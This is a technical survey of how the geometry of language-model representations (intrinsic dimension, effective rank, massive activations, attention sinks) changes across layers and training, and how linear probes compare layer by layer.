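Even which words come last can change the result. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) found that nouns had a much higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B when the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When both groups were limited to 25 words with 400 occurrences each, the prepositions had the higher dimension.

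The reason is that occurrences of the same word tend to cluster, so a word's frequency in the sample affects whether its neighbours are the same word or other words. Suppose a sample has 10,000 states and GRIDE compares the 32nd and 64th neighbours. If every final word occurs 400 times, both neighbours can be occurrences of the same word, and the estimate describes how that word's state varies with context. If every word occurs only ten times, both neighbours must be other words, and the estimate describes the variety of the vocabulary. If a word occurs 33 to 64 times, the 32nd neighbour can be the same word but the 64th can't.

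Osman and colleagues tested this with samples of 10,000 nouns in context, ranging from one noun repeated 10,000 times to 10,000 different nouns. At six neighbourhood sizes, the switch began where the farther neighbour's rank equals the number of occurrences per noun, as the counting argument predicts. Fewer nouns gave a higher dimension below that point and a lower one above it.

Ordinary text mixes these cases. In 10,000 sequences cut off at random points, "the" may be the last word several hundred times, while most words appear in that position only once or twice. An intrinsic dimension for such a sample combines variation among sequences that end in the same common word with variation between rare words.

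The mixture also changes with depth. Up to the middle layers, nearly all the nearest neighbours that could be occurrences of the same noun are. In the samples with the most nouns, that fraction falls to between 0.2 and 0.4 by the final layers. This makes sense if late states are organised more by the next word than by the current one. For example, two occurrences of "bank" should separate if one precedes "account" and the other "of". As the clusters loosen, neighbourhoods that contained one word begin to include others, which raises the dimension in the last layers for samples near the switching point.

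That could explain some of the second peak in the five models Cheng and colleagues studied, but it could not explain the late rise for MMLU questions without worked examples if all those prompts end with the same token.

The estimators themselves are also open to some doubt. Mabrok attributes the maximum-likelihood method's higher values to a known bias in small samples, whereas Osman and colleagues describe its bias as downward in high dimensions. They also cite Schulte and Rügamer, who found that common estimators do not track the true intrinsic dimension of a representation. The values are therefore more useful for comparing layers on a fixed sample than for counting the features a model uses. Even a comparison between layers can mislead if the neighbours change.

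A global measure of dimension does not require a choice of neighbours. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one such measure, the participation ratio of the tokens within a document, averaged over 96 long documents and eight trained models. Across the layers, it rises slightly at first and then declines gradually, and it is typically about 117 in the second half of the network.

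Song and colleagues leave out the final layer and tokens with unusually long vectors, so their result can't rule out a collapse at the output. They find a mild contraction in the layers before the final one. By contrast, when they replaced the weights inside the layers with random ones, most of the resulting networks drifted with depth, either towards collapse or towards noise spread over many directions.

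The table compares the samples and layers behind these results.

| Study | Vectors compared | State measured | Towards the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Last tokens of 10,000 text sequences | Residual stream, with the last point normalised in at least some models | Falls, then a second peak |
| Doimo and colleagues | Last tokens of 9,181 questions | Normalised input to each layer | Falls, then depends on the prompt |
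| Joshi and colleagues | Last tokens of multiple-choice questions | MLP output and residual stream | Clear fall in the MLP output only |
| Mabrok | About 1,800 tokens at all positions | Hidden state at every layer | Falls by 36% to 53% from the peak |
| Song and colleagues | Tokens of one document | Residual stream before the final layer | Gradual decline |

### Three phases of training

A model's geometry can also contract during training, which is distinct from contracting with depth. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked the last token's state in the last layer during the training of OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. At each saved checkpoint, they ran 15,000 web texts through the model and computed the effective rank of these states.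 They call this measure RankMe, but compute it from the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix instead of the singular values, which gives lower numbers.

The training loss falls almost steadily, but the effective rank goes through three phases. It drops quickly while the learning rate is ramping up, then grows two- to threefold, and later contracts again as variation concentrates along the strongest directions. OLMo-2 7B may go through further rounds of expansion and contraction late in training.

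Li and colleagues found the same sequence in the middle layers, so the fall in effective rank late in training is not limited to the layers near the output.

The phases coincide with changes in what the models can do. During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions come to match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, comes during the later contraction. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, correlates negatively with effective rank over training, between $-0.62$ and $-0.89$ depending on the model. Both quantities change as training goes on, so these correlations don't show that contraction improves a model.

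Cheng and colleagues also measured Pythia checkpoints and found that intrinsic dimension grows at every layer until training ends at step 143,000. The two results are compatible because a few directions can take up a growing share of the total variance, which lowers the effective rank, while nearby states differ in more and more ways. Whether effective rank or intrinsic dimension matters for a readout depends on where the information lies.

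Li and colleagues have some direct evidence on that question. When they removed the ten directions with the most variance from the models' representations, SciQ accuracy hardly changed, from 0.838 to 0.849 in Pythia-1B and from 0.970 to 0.966 in OLMo-2-7B. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.225 and 0.155, below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Even keeping the top 50 gave only about 0.31. The models' answers thus depended almost entirely on directions other than the ones that dominate effective rank.

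Training after this stage can raise or lower the effective rank. In a Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuning on example answers and then on human preferences raised it, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered it. A late-layer value from a chat model therefore also depends on this later training.

### Why predicting one token could favour few directions

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues studied a much simpler model, in which a linear map turns each input into a state $h$ and a second matrix turns $h$ into logits. They then worked out how gradient descent changes the strength $\sigma_i$ of each direction, meaning its singular value:

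$$\dot\sigma_i = -\eta\, g_i\,\sigma_i.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ measures how the current prediction errors line up with direction $i$. A direction that is already strong grows faster in absolute terms, but the effective rank falls only if the errors also line up more closely with the strong directions. If $g_i$ were equal for all directions, they would grow by the same percentage and their shares would stay the same.

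In the simulation, the model first learns to separate the frequent tokens, and the directions it uses for this become dominant. It then has to separate the rare tokens, but it has fewer dimensions than tokens and can't give each token its own direction, so it encodes much of the new information along the dominant ones. After about 200 steps, the largest eigenvalue grows faster than the second, and the effective rank drops. When Li and colleagues gave all tokens equal frequency, or gave the state enough dimensions, the rank rose and then levelled off. Real language models have uneven token frequencies and far more tokens than dimensions. However, they are not linear, and the derivation assumes that learning one input does not affect the others.

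For a task with few possible answers, the gradient of the loss gives a more direct argument. With respect to the normalised final state, it is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_v \left(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v\ \text{is the correct token}]\right)w_v,$$

where $w_v$ is again token $v$'s row in the unembedding matrix. The coefficients add up to zero. If the model puts nearly all its probability on $K$ tokens, and the correct token is one of them, the gradient lies almost entirely within $K-1$ directions, which run along the differences between those tokens' rows. For the answers A to D, that makes three. Training on such questions separates the final states along at most three directions, and the loss gives the model no reason to preserve the question's subject there.

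It doesn't strongly push the model to erase the subject either, because variation that leaves the logits unchanged doesn't affect the loss. For ordinary text, where any of tens of thousands of tokens may come next, the limit of $K-1$ hardly restricts the state. We should therefore expect a small final dimension for a sample of similar questions, while a sample of varied text can have a large one. This fits the continued decline for MMLU prompts with worked examples, which make it clear that a letter must follow. Without the examples the dimension rises again, perhaps because the model is less certain what kind of token comes next.

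### Collapse from the output inwards in small transformers

The clearest case of a collapse concentrated at the output comes from models trained only on short algorithmic tasks. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* trained six transformers, with 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting, addition and modular arithmetic (finding the remainder after a division). RankMe, computed on 200 examples of a single task, fell sharply during the first 200 to 1,000 training steps and then recovered.

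When dimensionality was at its lowest, the layers nearest the output had collapsed most. This held in all 32 cases, covering eight tasks at each of the four model sizes with layer-by-layer measurements. The difference between the first and last layers ranged from 30% to 84%, and some of the largest differences were on modular arithmetic.

| Model size | Number of layers | RankMe, first layer | RankMe, last layer |
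|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 million parameters | 4 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| 7.4 million parameters | 6 | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 million parameters | 8 | 14.8 | 2.3 |

The fall from 14.8 to 2.3 was measured on modular arithmetic at the lowest point of the collapse, before the models could do the task. Once a model had learned the task, its middle layers recovered and diversified while the last layer stayed compressed.

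The low value for modular arithmetic may reflect the task. Remainders go round in a circle, like the hours on a clock, and a circle needs only two dimensions. The last layer's minimum for this task was about 2 at all six model sizes, whereas for multiplication it rose with model size.

A growing component shared by all the states could also explain the fall in RankMe. The study's formula for RankMe, like the original, does not subtract the mean state. Early in training, a model might learn which characters are common in answers and add nearly the same vector to every state. RankMe would then fall even if the states differed from one another as much as before.

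Linear probes could read the answers from the compressed last layer, which had the fewest effective directions. At the last checkpoint before each model reached 50% accuracy on a task, a probe on the final layer's states predicted the correct output token in 70% to 99% of cases. The 25-million-parameter model solved 48% of modular arithmetic problems, while the probe was right 79% of the time. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the model had to get the whole answer right and the probe predicted one token at a time. On the number-comparison task, a probe did well even on an untrained model. The probes did not test whether other information was still readable.

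The study suggests that the output layers collapse first because they are closest to the loss and receive the strongest gradients. An experiment that froze one layer at a time during the collapse was inconclusive. In one run of the smallest model, freezing the output layer made the model learn addition 14,000 steps later, while freezing the input layer made it learn 8,000 steps earlier. In a second run with a different random seed, freezing either layer delayed learning.

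Large language models probably behave differently from the small transformers. The small transformers have a vocabulary of 41 characters and vectors of 128 to 1,024 coordinates, so they have more dimensions than tokens. The simplified model of Li and colleagues shows only expansion under that condition, so its mechanism can't explain their collapse. The small transformers also learn only from the tokens of an answer, whereas a language model must predict every token of varied text. With 200 examples of one task, the last layer may have little to represent except a handful of possible outputs.

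The same study measured RankMe in three Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts such as factual questions, analogies and random passages from the Pile. It fell by 50% to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps and then partly recovered, so the early collapse does occur in language models. Cheng and colleagues' intermediate Pythia checkpoints start at step 512, which may be why their curves show only growth.

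The order in which layers collapse is less certain, since all 32 cases of output-first collapse come from the small transformers. The later contraction in Pythia-2.8B was also far milder than the early one. On Pile text, RankMe fell 7%, from 520 at step 100,000 to 484 at the end of training. An effective rank of 520 requires at least 520 vectors, so this measurement must pool several tokens from each of its 200 texts. On varied text, a trained language model still uses hundreds of directions in its final layer, compared with about two for modular arithmetic in the small models at their lowest point.

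## The first token's large norm: compression in the middle layers, expansion at the end

In many language models, the dimensionality of the token representations within a single text is lowest in the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy in Pythia-410M on Wikipedia text and found that it dipped sharply at mid-depth and then recovered. The dip was deeper in larger Pythia models and deepened during training. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba, a recurrent-style model without attention, had a flatter curve. An image model that predicts patches in order showed the same dip, so Skean and colleagues attributed it to left-to-right prediction, but they left the underlying cause open.

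They found only mild compression in the outputs of the attention and MLP steps. Entropy dropped markedly only after the model had added these outputs to the residual stream, so something already in the stream must dominate the sum.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop to the norm, or length, of the first token's vector. They ran 7,500 school maths problems through six models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and two Pythia models. Entropy fell at the layer where this norm jumped, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in entropy and the norm had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia-410M, the jump came at layer 5 regardless of the input text.

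### How the first token gets so long

The extra length comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' vectors. These coordinates are the same for every text. In the Llama model that *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) examines, they are 788, 1384 and 4062.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how these values arise in Llama 2 7B. Attention lets a token see only itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. For that token, the attention step reduces to a fixed linear map, which pushes its state towards a particular direction $s$. An early MLP then responds to that direction roughly as

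$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot\tilde h)^2,$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalised state, $s$ has length 1, and $\lambda_k$ is very large for a handful of coordinates $k$. Normalisation gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt{4096}=64$. If it points exactly along $s$, the squared term is 4,096, but at a cosine of 0.1 it is only 41. Most tokens have almost no component along $s$, so their values stay ordinary.

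Whether a token produces a massive activation depends far more on its position than on its identity. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.9% of the vocabulary produced one in first position, but these tokens rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and newlines sometimes produce one later in the text, because early attention heads make them attend mainly to themselves.

Once the MLP has written these values, they stay in the residual stream until a later layer cancels them. This explains the pattern in Skean and colleagues' measurements, because one early update can dominate the running sum for most of the network even though later updates are individually varied.

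### Why one long vector lowers the entropy

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a sufficiently long first token forces the entropy down. Let the rows of $X$ be the token states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ of one text, without centring. The square of the largest singular value is the most squared length that any one direction can capture:

$$\sigma_1^2=\max_{\|v\|=1}\|Xv\|^2=\max_{\|v\|=1}\sum_i (x_i\cdot v)^2.$$

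Any particular choice of $v$ gives a lower bound, so take the direction of the first token, $v=x_0/\|x_0\|$. The first token contributes its whole squared length, $M=\|x_0\|^2$. Every other token contributes $\|x_i\|^2\cos^2\theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ is its angle to the first. If $R$ is the total squared length of the other tokens and $\alpha$ is the fraction of it that lies along $v$, then

$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\ge\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

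Suppose the first token has norm 1,000 and 99 others have norm 10. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is $99\times100=9{,}900$. Even if all the others are perpendicular to the first, so that $\alpha=0$, one direction holds $1{,}000{,}000/1{,}009{,}900$, or 99%, of the squared length. The entropy is at most 0.10, which it reaches when the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 99 directions. The effective rank is therefore at most $e^{0.10}$, about 1.1, even though the other 99 tokens may point in 99 different directions.

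Pythia-410M is close to this limit in its middle layers, where $\sigma_1^2$ nearly equals both the first token's squared norm and the sum of all tokens' squared norms.

Centring removes a shift that all the states share, but it doesn't help here. In the example, the mean contains one hundredth of the first token's vector. Subtracting the mean leaves the first token with 99% of its length and adds $-x_0/100$ to each of the others. This added vector has length 10, the same as the token's own vector. The first token's direction still accounts for about 99% of the variance. Rescaling all the tokens to the same length, as Haim and McNamee do, would prevent the first token from dominating.

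This fits the results of Eliasof (2026). *How Language Models Compress and Compare* centred the token states and still found the lowest effective rank in the middle layers, in all 14 models studied and on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Eliasof attributes the late rise in rank to the comparison of answers, because late-layer covariances between the context and the options depended on the type of question. Both accounts could be right, since a pattern among the ordinary tokens would be clearer in the spectrum once the first token stopped dominating it.

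### Removing the massive activation

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the cause by deleting the MLP's update to the first token at the layer that creates the massive activation. They left the attention update and all the other tokens' updates in place. Llama 3 8B needed only one deletion, in the first layer. Entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, and the first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms.

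The paper gives these values in bits but labels similar plots as normalised entropy, which is a fraction of the maximum. For a 100-token prompt, 0.5 bits would mean an effective rank of 1.4, and half the maximum entropy would mean 10. The experiment shows in either case that the massive activation causes the further fall to 0.02, but the dimensionality that remains without it depends on which unit is correct.

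Qwen2 7B and Pythia-410M build up the massive activation through updates at several layers. Deleting one of these updates weakened the compression, and deleting all of them eliminated it. In Gemma 7B, all tokens start with large norms, and the model reaches the same imbalance by shrinking those of the ordinary tokens. The entropy depends on the ratio of the norms, as the bound implies.

### Attention sinks are a separate effect

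Massive activations usually occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink there if it gives that token at least 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, between 85% and 100% of heads met this threshold, and deleting the MLP update reduced that share to zero. In Pythia-410M, however, the deletions removed the compression but left the sinks in place.

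The exception matters because the paper calls sinks and compression "two sides of the same coin". Sun and colleagues dispute the link between sinks and massive activations. They trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch and measured perplexity (lower means better prediction), the share of heads with sinks, and the largest activation.

| Variant | Perplexity | Heads with sinks | Largest activation |
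|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Element-wise squashing function instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate on each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The second and third variants keep their sinks, but their activations are much smaller. The last has activations ten times as large as the standard model's but far fewer sinks. So neither effect requires the other, and a model can predict text equally well without large activations.

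Other work also shows that sinks can survive without massive activations. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* restored sinks in models with no massive activations by removing the sink token's value vector, which other tokens receive when they attend to that token. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suppressed massive activations by weakening the gradients that flow through the value vectors during training, and the sinks persisted. This second paper suggests that sinks come first and that massive activations develop to regulate the gradients the sinks cause.

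None of this affects the entropy bound, which requires only that one vector be much longer than the rest. It does weaken the broader theory of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, in which massive activations make a model stop mixing information between tokens while compressing their representations. If sinks limit the mixing, a model could stop mixing without any fall in entropy.

### The last 15% of the layers

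The first token's norm becomes less dominant and the entropy rises again over roughly the last 15% of the network's depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the other tokens' norms start rising around the middle of the network and rise sharply near the end, while the first token's norm levels off or falls. The ratio of the first token's norm to the other tokens' norms drops from more than 1,000 to less than 10.

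That change alone can produce a large re-expansion. The next table uses 100 mutually perpendicular token vectors, with the first fixed at a norm of 1,000. Only the norm of the other 99 changes, and no vector changes direction.

| Norm of the other tokens | First token's share of squared length | Effective rank (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 92% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50% | 20 |
| 300 | 10% | 86 |

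Real token vectors aren't perpendicular, so their effective rank would be lower, but the same reasoning applies. Prompt entropy can rise near the output without the model using new directions.

The final cancellation is often more abrupt than "the last 15%" suggests. Sun and colleagues found that the updates that remove the massive activations fall within the last four layers in all seven models. In Llama 2 7B, the removal happens in layer 31 of 32. In Llama 3 8B, only the MLP of the last layer removes them, so a measurement that stops one layer earlier would miss the removal. A measurement taken after the final normalisation would show higher entropy even if the model had cancelled nothing, because RMSNorm gives all tokens nearly the same length.

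The growth of the other tokens follows partly from the architecture. Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning that they normalise the input to each attention or MLP step but never the residual stream itself. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple estimate of the result. If a state is the sum of $n$ independent updates of length 1, the cross terms average to zero and

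$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h\|^2=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,\|u_l\|^2=n,$$

so its length grows as $\sqrt n$. The 64 attention and MLP updates of a 32-layer model would give a length of about 8. Updates that point along the existing state lengthen it faster, because their lengths add directly.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found both effects in Llama 3.1 70B in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* The residual stream grows rapidly, and updates become small relative to it around the middle of the network, then relatively larger again in the last few layers. Updates tend to point against the existing state in most of the first half of the network and along it in the second half. Much of the late growth could therefore strengthen existing content.

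Averages over all tokens can exaggerate how much ordinary tokens grow. *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) trained a pre-norm model by adding layers in stages. The typical coordinate size (root mean square) rose from 119 to 425 at tokens marking document boundaries, but only from 7.1 to 11.5 at ordinary tokens. In a model that normalised the stream after each update, both stayed below 2.5.

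### What a probe on last tokens sees

A probe trained on the last token of each text is not trained on the first token's vector, which accounts for the entire 99% in the worked example. The probe's points therefore need not be squeezed together in the middle-layer valley or spread out during the late recovery.

The first token's vector also carries little information about the text. If a model begins every text with the same special token, that token's state is identical for all texts at every layer, because it can't attend to later tokens. A constant vector can't help a classifier directly, so the compression it causes doesn't explain why text classifiers do well on middle layers in the tests by Skean and colleagues and by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Sinks could still help indirectly, because they change what the other tokens receive through attention.

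The valley seems to depend on including the large-norm tokens, since Song and colleagues found only a gradual decline within documents when they excluded those tokens.

Two kinds of probe are exceptions. The first is trained on the last tokens of texts that end in full stops or newlines. Some of these tokens may have massive activations, and a few rows with very large norms could then dominate the training data. The second averages all the tokens of a text, as Skean and colleagues do for their dataset entropy. Averaging divides the first token's vector by the number of tokens, so a constant vector of norm 1,000 contributes a vector of norm 20 to the average of a 50-token text and one of norm 10 to that of a 100-token text. Differences in text length then create a strong direction in the data, whatever the texts are about.

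### Intrinsic dimension follows uncertainty about the next token

Intrinsic dimension is much less sensitive to one long vector, because each token contributes only the ratio of its distances to its neighbours. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) estimated intrinsic dimension within each of 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens, using GRIDE with the second and fourth nearest neighbours. In Llama 3 8B it peaked in the early to middle layers, where the first token keeps prompt entropy near zero. So the other tokens can vary in more ways locally while nearly all the squared length lies along one direction.

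Texts with a higher intrinsic dimension were harder to predict. From the early layers onwards in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, the logarithm of the dimension correlated positively with the average surprisal of the next token, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for OPT. Shuffling the tokens, which makes a text much less predictable, raised the peak dimension. Cheng and colleagues found that shuffling lowers it when the sample is the last tokens of different texts rather than the tokens within one text, so results from one kind of sample don't carry over to the other.

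Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation by following the states through the unembedding. In Llama, the log dimension of the last layer's states correlated at 0.98 with that of the logits, which in turn correlated at 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions. A simple case suggests why. If a model's prediction is equally likely to be any probability distribution over $D$ tokens, its expected entropy is

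$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1D.$$

That comes to 1.9 for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100, so uncertainty tends to be greater when there are more possible continuations. The relation doesn't always hold, however, because doubling all the logits makes every prediction more confident but leaves the ratios of distances, and therefore the intrinsic dimension, unchanged.

Because of the correlation, the dimension measured near the output depends on the choice of texts, even for a given layer and estimator. Predictable texts can have a lower within-prompt dimension than difficult ones even if the model has discarded nothing a probe could use.

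## Text-classification probes compared layer by layer

A direct way to test how much a probe loses by using the last layer is to train the same kind of probe at every layer and compare the scores on new texts. Measures of geometry can't establish the size of this loss. Studies that make the comparison usually find that the last layer is worse than the best one, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to 16 percentage points.

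A last-layer probe can be less accurate than the best layer's probe and still be useful, for example if accuracy is 95% in the middle of a model and 90% at the end. Researchers also tend to overstate the gap when they pick the best layer using the same test scores they report. Suppose twelve layers are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the twelve scores will then exceed the last layer's by 1.6 points on average.

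### Embedding benchmarks

Skean and colleagues tested every layer of models including Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a collection of tests for vectors that represent whole texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The best layer, often near the middle, scored 2 to 16 points higher than the last on average.

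Only ten of the 32 tasks are classification tasks, for which MTEB trains a linear classifier. The other 22 are clustering, reranking, pair-matching and sentence-similarity tasks, which use the distances or similarities between vectors directly. A few coordinates with very large values can sharply lower those scores without affecting a linear probe, as in GPT-2's last layer. The range of 2 to 16 points is therefore not an estimate of how much a linear probe loses.

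A late drop in probe accuracy isn't common to all transformers either. When Skean and colleagues trained probes to classify photographs, accuracy rose through the last layer in four image models. It peaked in the middle only in AIM, the patch-predicting model that also has the mid-depth entropy dip. They attribute both the peak and the dip to left-to-right prediction. BERT doesn't fit this explanation well, because it processes text in both directions and its probe accuracy still peaks at an intermediate layer.

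Classification scores seem to peak later in newer language models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) ran MTEB on Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Classification scores rose at first, dipped around the middle and then recovered, usually peaking within the last few layers, though not always at the very last. Both studies advise against using the last layer by default, but Skean and colleagues favor the middle of the network, while the results of Rizwan and colleagues suggest moving back only a few layers.

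The choice of token could also matter. Rizwan and colleagues tested whether a sentence lies closer to a paraphrase than to a sentence that shares most of its words but means something else. Averaging all the tokens generally worked better than using the last token alone. Results from the last token improved little through the middle layers, and the models separated paraphrases from lookalikes more reliably only in the later layers.

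### The same questions read in two ways

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear classifiers on four sets of multiple-choice questions and on SST-2, a set of sentences labeled positive or negative. They used five models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. Performance on these tasks and on MTEB peaked at 25% to 75% of the models' depth, where it was 10% to 20% higher than in the early and late layers.

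Next-token prediction, by contrast, kept improving through the last layer. Logit-lens perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last. Even on the same dataset, the science questions of ARC Easy, probe accuracy declined after the middle layers, whereas logit-lens accuracy stayed roughly flat until 40% to 60% of the depth and then rose sharply.

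The two results are compatible because the methods measure different things. The logit lens scores the words of each candidate answer, and those words change from question to question. A probe uses fixed directions to identify the correct option for every question. Late layers could make "magnet" more likely after one question and "Moon" after another without a fixed direction for "the second option is correct".

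Some of the 10% to 20% may also come from how the researchers trained the probes. They used one pass through the data and a learning rate of 0.0005 at every layer, and they don't specify the pooling or any penalty on large weights. For a logistic probe trained by plain gradient descent, a step on one example changes that example's own score by

$$\Delta(w\cdot h) = \eta\,(y-p)\,\|h\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $y$ is the correct label (0 or 1) and $p$ is the probability the probe gave to label 1. With $\eta = 0.0005$, the change is at most 0.05 for a state of length 10 but can reach 5 for a state of length 100. States get longer with depth, so the same settings could train a probe too slowly in early layers and make it unstable in late ones, unless the researchers rescaled the states first.

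### Fifty-eight properties of words

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) tested 58 measures of individual words, including how common a word is, how concrete it is and how pleasant people find it. They compared five decoder models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and five much smaller encoder models, which read in both directions like BERT.

Tikhomirova and Wulff presented each word on its own, in a fixed question about its meaning, and in 50 sentences from the web whose vectors they averaged. The input to each probe is the states of the word's own tokens, averaged if there are several, with normalisation applied at every layer. The probes are ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on squared weights, here a strong one (between 1,000 and 10,000).

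A probe's score, called selectivity, is its $R^2$ (the share of the variation in human ratings that it explains) minus the $R^2$ of a probe trained on shuffled ratings. No property in any model had its highest selectivity at the final layer. In the decoders, only 0.86% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the layers, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly.

The average loss was modest, however, with selectivity 0.07 lower and plain $R^2$ 0.051 lower in the last fifth of the decoders' layers. Presenting a word in context instead of on its own raised median selectivity by 0.112, so choosing the wrong input could reduce selectivity more than reading a late layer. A word on its own is a particularly poor input for a decoder if the tokeniser adds no start token, because the word's first token is then the first token of the text, and a massive activation may dominate its state.

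For the encoders, the conclusion depends on the score used. The last fifth of layers contained 7.41% of the best layers by selectivity but 29.66% by plain $R^2$, more than the 20% expected from an even spread. The results differ because probes trained on shuffled ratings had negative $R^2$, as low as −0.58, and subtracting it raises selectivity. For example, a layer with an $R^2$ of 0.50 and a shuffled score of −0.30 has a selectivity of 0.80, while a layer with a better $R^2$ of 0.55 and a shuffled score of −0.10 has only 0.65. Selectivity can therefore be higher for a layer because its probes overfit random ratings more badly.

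### How a perfect score can hide a loss

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, measured how well probes detect which demographic group a sentence mentions, such as men or women, or young or elderly employees. They probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base for gender, race, religion and age. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, standardised each coordinate, and trained a logistic regression with a moderate L2 penalty (scikit-learn's default, $C=1$).

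When every sentence mentioned a group, AUROC was close to 1 at every layer. Hai and Li then used 300 sentences, of which only 30% mentioned a group, and gave the rest random labels. The last layer was never the best in this harder test. It trailed the best layer by 0.9 to 6.0 AUROC points, with larger gaps in BERT. In five of the eight model-attribute combinations, the best layer was layer 1 or 2, which makes sense for a property that depends on single words.

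The smallest of these gaps may be noise. In the middle layers of the two models, scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.4 points across random splits of the data, and choosing the best of a dozen layers adds an upward bias. A gap of 6.0 points is harder to explain by these effects.

The easy test could not have detected a moderate loss. Hai and Li model the two groups as Gaussian clouds whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sentences mention a group and the others lie midway between the clouds, the highest possible AUROC is

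$$\alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences, one sentence or neither mentions a group. With $\alpha = 1$, reducing the separation from 10 to 4 lowers the maximum only from 1.000 to 0.998. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the same reduction lowers it from 0.755 to 0.722.

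The last layer could therefore bring the groups much closer together without affecting the probe's success on the easy test, while lowering its score on the hard one by about three points. The probe might also have more trouble finding the right direction there, since only about 90 of its 300 sentences are informative. Either way, the last layer still contains the information in linear form, because a probe with clean examples recovers it almost perfectly.

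### A study in which the final layer cost little

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found almost no cost to reading the final layer. They were studying what happens when one model checks another and both make the same mistake. They define false agreement as the share of false claims that the readers of both models accept as true. A reader can be a model's own yes-or-no answer or a linear probe on its states. If the two readers wrongly accept fractions $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

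$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two probes each accept 20% of the false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they will both accept 8.8% of those claims. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 4%.

Gorbett and colleagues followed each claim with the question "Is this claim true?" and the answer "Yes" or "No", then read the model's state at the answer token. They used two probes. The mass-mean probe uses the direction from the average state for false claims to the average state for true ones, and the other is a logistic regression. Across 15 open models and five datasets, the final-layer probes had a false agreement of about 9%.

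A test of the effect of depth compared the final layer with states at half and three-quarters of the depth in nine models, which form 36 pairs. False agreement was 9.9% at the final layer and 10.1% at three-quarters depth. The 95% interval for the difference was −0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

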